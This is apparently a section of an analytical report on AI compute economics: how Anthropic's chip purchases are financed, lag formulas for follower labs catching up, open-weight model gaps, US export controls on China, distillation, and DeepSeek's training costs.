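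Other companies, rather than Anthropic itself, are doing most of this borrowing. One is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. Others borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centres, and Google covers part of those lenders' loss if the rent stops.

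Broadcom's backing lowers the cost of borrowing. The largest part of the chip debt, the $24 billion Broadcom backs, carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without its backing carries 8.5%. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost an extra $660 million a year. The backing accounts for only part of that difference, because the lenders without it are also last in line for repayment.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the frontier. That conclusion applies much better to Anthropic than to a start-up, because Anthropic had billions of dollars in revenue, fast growth and a supplier willing to guarantee its debts. Lenders committed only 13% of the money for chips without such a guarantee.

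Suppliers do have reasons to help newcomers. Google and Broadcom sell more chips when Anthropic grows, even though Google competes with it, and Nvidia's investment in SSI follows the same logic. A chip maker with one dominant customer would have to accept that customer's prices. As long as several suppliers want to sell more chips, a promising challenger has a fair chance of finding one that will finance it.

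But challengers have still raised little compared with what Anthropic spends on compute. SSI's roughly $8 billion would cover about ten weeks of that spending, and the total raised by the five new laboratories in the earlier table would cover about five months. The challengers would also be renting chips in a tight market. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly chip prices had risen about 30% in 2026, which it attributed largely to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

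A training run of 1e26 FLOP would cost about $137 million at the earlier price plus 30%, which any of those laboratories could afford. But they could not afford all the experiments that Anthropic runs before choosing what to train, so they would have to manage with far fewer or learn from what the leaders have already done.

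## How quickly others catch up

A developer that can't afford to train today's best model may be able to build an equally good one next year, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. By then the leader will probably have something better. The best open-weight models currently trail the leading models by three or four months on general tests and by longer in some fields. That lag is shorter than one would expect from the difference in compute.

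### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how falling costs spread AI capabilities. The number of operations a dollar buys depends on hardware prices, and the performance those operations produce depends on training methods. Both increase over time, so a given level of performance costs less. For example, training a network to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

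These improvements let more developers afford any given level of performance (the access effect) and give each developer better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose a new capability costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls tenfold a year. A company with $1 billion can train it immediately, one with $100 million can train it after a year, and one with $1 million can train it after three years. By then, $1 billion buys a thousand times as much effective compute, so the richest company has probably moved on to capabilities that nobody else can afford.

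Under these assumptions, followers never overtake the leader, but they can match it if performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. More compute hardly improves them, so a small developer's program is as useful as a large developer's.

The gap can also widen. Large developers have raised their budgets faster than small ones, and they increasingly keep their best methods secret. A company that loses its technical lead may still keep its customers if it has built its model into software they already use.

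### A shrinking gap that takes longer to close

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the leader's advantage eventually shrinks even without a practical ceiling. It compares two developers that both start with a $1,000 training run. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 every year, while the leader's budget grows about 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold.

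With a Chinchilla-type scaling law, the difference in their pretraining loss after t years is

difference = R × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

where R is the reducible loss they both start with, about 0.85 with the paper's constants. The table follows from this formula. The last column shows how long ago the leader had the effective compute that the meek developer has now.

| Years | Leader's budget | Difference in loss | Meek developer's lag |
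|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | about $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because both models are approaching the same minimum. The meek developer's models therefore become nearly as good as the leader's at predicting text. But the developer takes longer and longer to match each new model from the leader, falling almost six months further behind every year.

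The conclusion assumes, among other things, that both developers' methods improve at the same rate. But many of the largest past gains depended on scale, and leading developers keep other improvements secret. If the meek developer's methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, the difference in loss after ten years would be about 0.25 instead of 0.09. The difference would still shrink eventually, but it would peak later and at a higher level.

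The scaling law also assumes that both models learn from the same kind of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) or on their own output, since these can learn things that human text doesn't contain. Their data are mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had drawn closer to the best scores on a knowledge exam, but in their comparison by model size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

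A small difference in accuracy can also matter a great deal on long tasks, where mistakes add up. If the follower's model gets 1% of steps wrong and the leader's gets 0.1% wrong, they score almost the same on a test of single steps. But the follower's model has a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake, while the leader's has the same chance of finishing 693.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this. If a performance measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the gap between the two developers eventually closes. If it has no limit, the gap normally closes only when performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. METR's time horizon has no upper limit and has grown much faster than that, so on this measure the leader would keep pulling ahead.

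In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a bigger computer. But when two programs play each other, the stronger one still wins. The argument that meek models (those trained with little compute) will catch up is therefore convincing for work that such a model can do well enough, but weak for competition or for tasks that keep getting longer.

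### A formula for the lag

Suppose a leader has just trained a model with C FLOP, and a follower can afford a run of only C/k. The follower's compute grows g times a year, while the compute needed to match that model falls a times a year. After t years, the follower can afford C × g^t / k and needs C / a^t. It catches up when these are equal:

lag in years = ln k / (ln a + ln g)

The table gives the lag in months if the follower's compute triples every year.

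| Leader's advantage in training compute (k) | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 times | 8.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 times | 12.6 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 25.2 | 16.2 | 10.6 |

The lag is proportional to the logarithm of k, the leader's compute advantage, so a hundredfold advantage keeps the leader ahead only twice as long as a tenfold one. The value of a should be the rate for catching up with existing models, which is probably higher than the rate for reaching new levels. If a is 20, MIRI's best guess, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of 6.7 months.

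A follower takes longer to catch up if its compute has stopped growing. With k = 10 and a = 10, its lag is a year instead of eight months. The lag also grows if the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's. For example, if the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's grows threefold, k rises from 10 to 28 in two years, and the lag at a = 10 rises from eight months to almost twelve.

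The formula leaves out the time a follower needs for experiments and for the training run. It also assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. Both make the estimates too short, so a follower that catches up sooner than the formula predicts must have some other help.

### How far behind followers are

Open-weight models provide the best measurements because anyone can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each model's weights became public with the date the first proprietary model with at least the same score on an Artificial Analysis index became publicly available.

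When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. But Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service since 24 October, so the company reached that level 53 days after Anthropic.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, with no clear trend.

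Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier on the ECI by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months rather than four. The two measures differ partly because the frontier moves in jumps.

Followers are further behind in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the same models only 3.4 and 2.2 months behind on a general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for the cybersecurity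 gap.

Cyber scores may soon become a poor measure of what followers can do. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A low score could therefore reflect the developer's choice rather than a lack of skill.

The measured lag also depends on the type of benchmark. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Tuning models to familiar tests could explain much of that difference.

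All these comparisons measure the lag from the date the leader releases a model. If the leader has already used the model internally for three months, a measured lag of three months is actually six. Anthropic had three unreleased models by November 2026, so the leaders' true advantage is probably longer than the published figures.

### The compute gap between America and China

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have much less compute than their American rivals. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in March 2025 that 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15% was in China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* that the top five American developers will have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones.

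Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

If efficiency rises tenfold a year and the follower's compute triples each year, a fivefold compute gap gives a lag of 5.7 months and a tenfold gap 8.1 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected a fivefold gap between countries to give a lag of three to six months. It pointed out that many companies share each country's chips, and estimated that OpenAI had only 5% to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put most of its chips into one project, that project could catch up or even lead.

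America's export controls are meant to widen the gap by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. According to the IFP, DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, say China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

Chinese factories can't yet replace those chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that in 2026 Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. Nvidia's best chips are also five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

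Smuggling and foreign data centres have weakened the export controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. xAI's Colossus used 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, so at the same rate 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million. That is close to the number of H100 equivalents Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

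Part of the evidence from Nanos and colleagues is that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending to China. The two governments count differently, since China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. Some of the servers also contain no AI chips. But Nanos and colleagues note that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many of them contain AI chips.

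On 19 November 2026, the United States tightened its rules to require a licence for data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS (2026), the government bureau that issued the rule, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions.

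It is too early to see the rule's effect in new models, but the lag formula gives a rough estimate. If the rule doubled the American advantage in training compute, it would add 2.4 months to the lag at a = 10 and 3.8 months at a = 3. The lag would increase more if the rule also slowed the growth of Chinese compute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. At a = 10, a tenfold gap in training compute would produce that lag if Chinese compute grew a little over twofold a year instead of threefold.

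Fogelson and colleagues argue that if a capability has an upper limit, export controls merely delay a rival, but that they can preserve a lasting advantage if it has none. A delay of a few months may still help a government worried about one dangerous capability, provided it uses the time to prepare.

### Why the measured lag is shorter

At a = 10 and g = 3, a three-month lag implies that the leader has only 2.3 times the follower's training compute, far less than the five- to tenfold gap in total compute. One reason for the difference is that the leader may put a smaller share of its compute into training. Suppose a leader has a million chips and uses 500,000 to serve customers, 400,000 for research and 100,000 for its next training run. A follower with 100,000 chips and few customers could put 50,000 into its own run. The leader would then have ten times the follower's total compute but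 only twice its training compute.

Fifty thousand H100s could finish a run of 9e25 FLOP in about 52 days. If most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 1e26 FLOP, several followers have enough chips to train a model with that much compute. But they may not have enough for the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train such models.

Published research reduces the need for those experiments, because a follower that reads it can skip much of the testing at scale. Chinese developers have been unusually open about their methods, and they borrow from one another. Chan gives the example of a form of sparse attention that DeepSeek introduced and Z.ai then adopted.

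Distillation can save even more. The follower sends a stronger model many thousands of problems, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. Its model can learn from every token of a worked solution, as in pretraining. The follower also spends less on writing examples and on RL runs in which a weak model mostly fails.

DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that a small model did far better when trained on a stronger model's solutions than when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). After RL, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba solved 47% of the problems on the AIME mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on R1's solutions, it solved 73%.

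American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling American models on a large scale. US officials have warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections, according to International Business Times' *China Turns to American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026). *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how leading Chinese developers released no flagship models for over two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences. Many people took this as proof that these developers had depended on distillation.

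Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's improvement came from its own architecture, including a new optimizer and a new form of attention. 佘 also points out that K3.1 Pro improved while the defences were in place. That is some evidence that Moonshot does not depend entirely on distillation, but K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, with much more RL, so it would have kept any benefit K3 got from distillation. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the follower's speed comes from distillation, so it is hard to predict what better defences would do.

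Benchmarks explain another part of the difference, because existing tests may not measure the leader's newest abilities. SemiAnalysis found that R1 scored impressively for its time but that people used it little for valuable work. People have used GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 more, which suggests that followers are now closer in practice as well as on tests.

### DeepSeek's five-million-dollar model

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a follower with little compute. The company released V3 on 26 December 2024 and its first full reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in America, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day.

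Much of the excitement concerned the cost of training V3, which DeepSeek's technical report put at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3e24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

According to the same report, the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also left out salaries. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the full cost, but at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up between 10% and 23% of spending on research and development compute. At those shares, V3's total compute bill would have been about $24 million to $56 million. That is still cheap, but the $5.6 million covered only one run, so it was misleading to compare it with an American company's whole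 budget, which covered years of research.

DeepSeek had borrowed the transformer and the general idea of mixture-of-experts, and it adapted multi-token prediction from work at Meta. But it had developed several of V3's other methods itself. One compresses the information the model stores about earlier tokens, so long texts take less memory to process. Another spreads work evenly among the experts without the usual loss of quality. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, and wrote code to reduce delays from the slow connections between their H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules.

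Before DeepSeek built R1, OpenAI had shown with o1 that a model could learn to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, but it hadn't published its training method and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek used a method from its own earlier work on mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This avoids training a second network to evaluate the answers. Trained with this method alone, R1-Zero went from solving 16% of AIME problems to over 70%.

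R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages, so DeepSeek made R1 by adding curated examples and further rounds of training. It later put the cost of this stage at $294,000, excluding the V3 base model. As with o1, the new stage was cheap only for a company that already had a strong base model.

OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models by training on their outputs. DeepSeek denied doing this deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained text from OpenAI's models. Even if DeepSeek copied some answers, it still had to get reinforcement learning to work, and it published enough for others to repeat the method.

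The two releases also show how quickly a lag can change. On Artificial Analysis's general index, V3 was almost ten months behind. R1 came out 25 days later, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of the o1 preview. DeepSeek's chips had hardly changed in those 25 days. It narrowed the gap by adopting a new method while that method still needed little compute.

### What it is worth to be second

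For many buyers, a cheap open-weight model a few months behind the best closed models is good enough. But Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks, so open models are always catching up and many people still pay for the best model.

How much a short lag matters depends on how long each new capability stays in demand. Suppose the first company to offer one earns $2 billion a month while it is alone, and each company earns $500 million a month once a rival arrives three months later. If the capability stays in demand for a year, the leader earns $10.5 billion and the follower $4.5 billion. If something better replaces it after six months, the leader earns $7.5 billion and the follower $1.5 billion. The lag is three months in both cases, but the follower's share of the revenue falls from 30% to 17%.

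In some contests, coming second is worth little or nothing. Pilz and colleagues mention trading, where a slightly faster program can take the whole profit, and lawsuits, where one side has to lose. A company also gains little from finding a security flaw that its rival has already reported. In such cases, a small advantage is enough for the leader if it is reliable.

Automated research could turn the same time lag into a larger capability gap. A four-month lag is about 5 ECI points when the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and would be about 9 if progress became twice as fast. If better methods also speed up the search for further ones, a developer who is a few months behind could never catch up.

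Countries have to consider both how good a model is and how many copies of it they can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. They remained some months behind on most measures, but the commentary's main argument still applies. If two countries had equally good models, the one with five times as many chips could run about five times as many agents, in its economy or in its laboratories.

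A follower can do a great deal of harm with a model that is no longer the best. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks after the developers had published the fixes but before users had received the update. An attacker only has to act before users update their browsers, which doesn't require a better model than the leading laboratory's.
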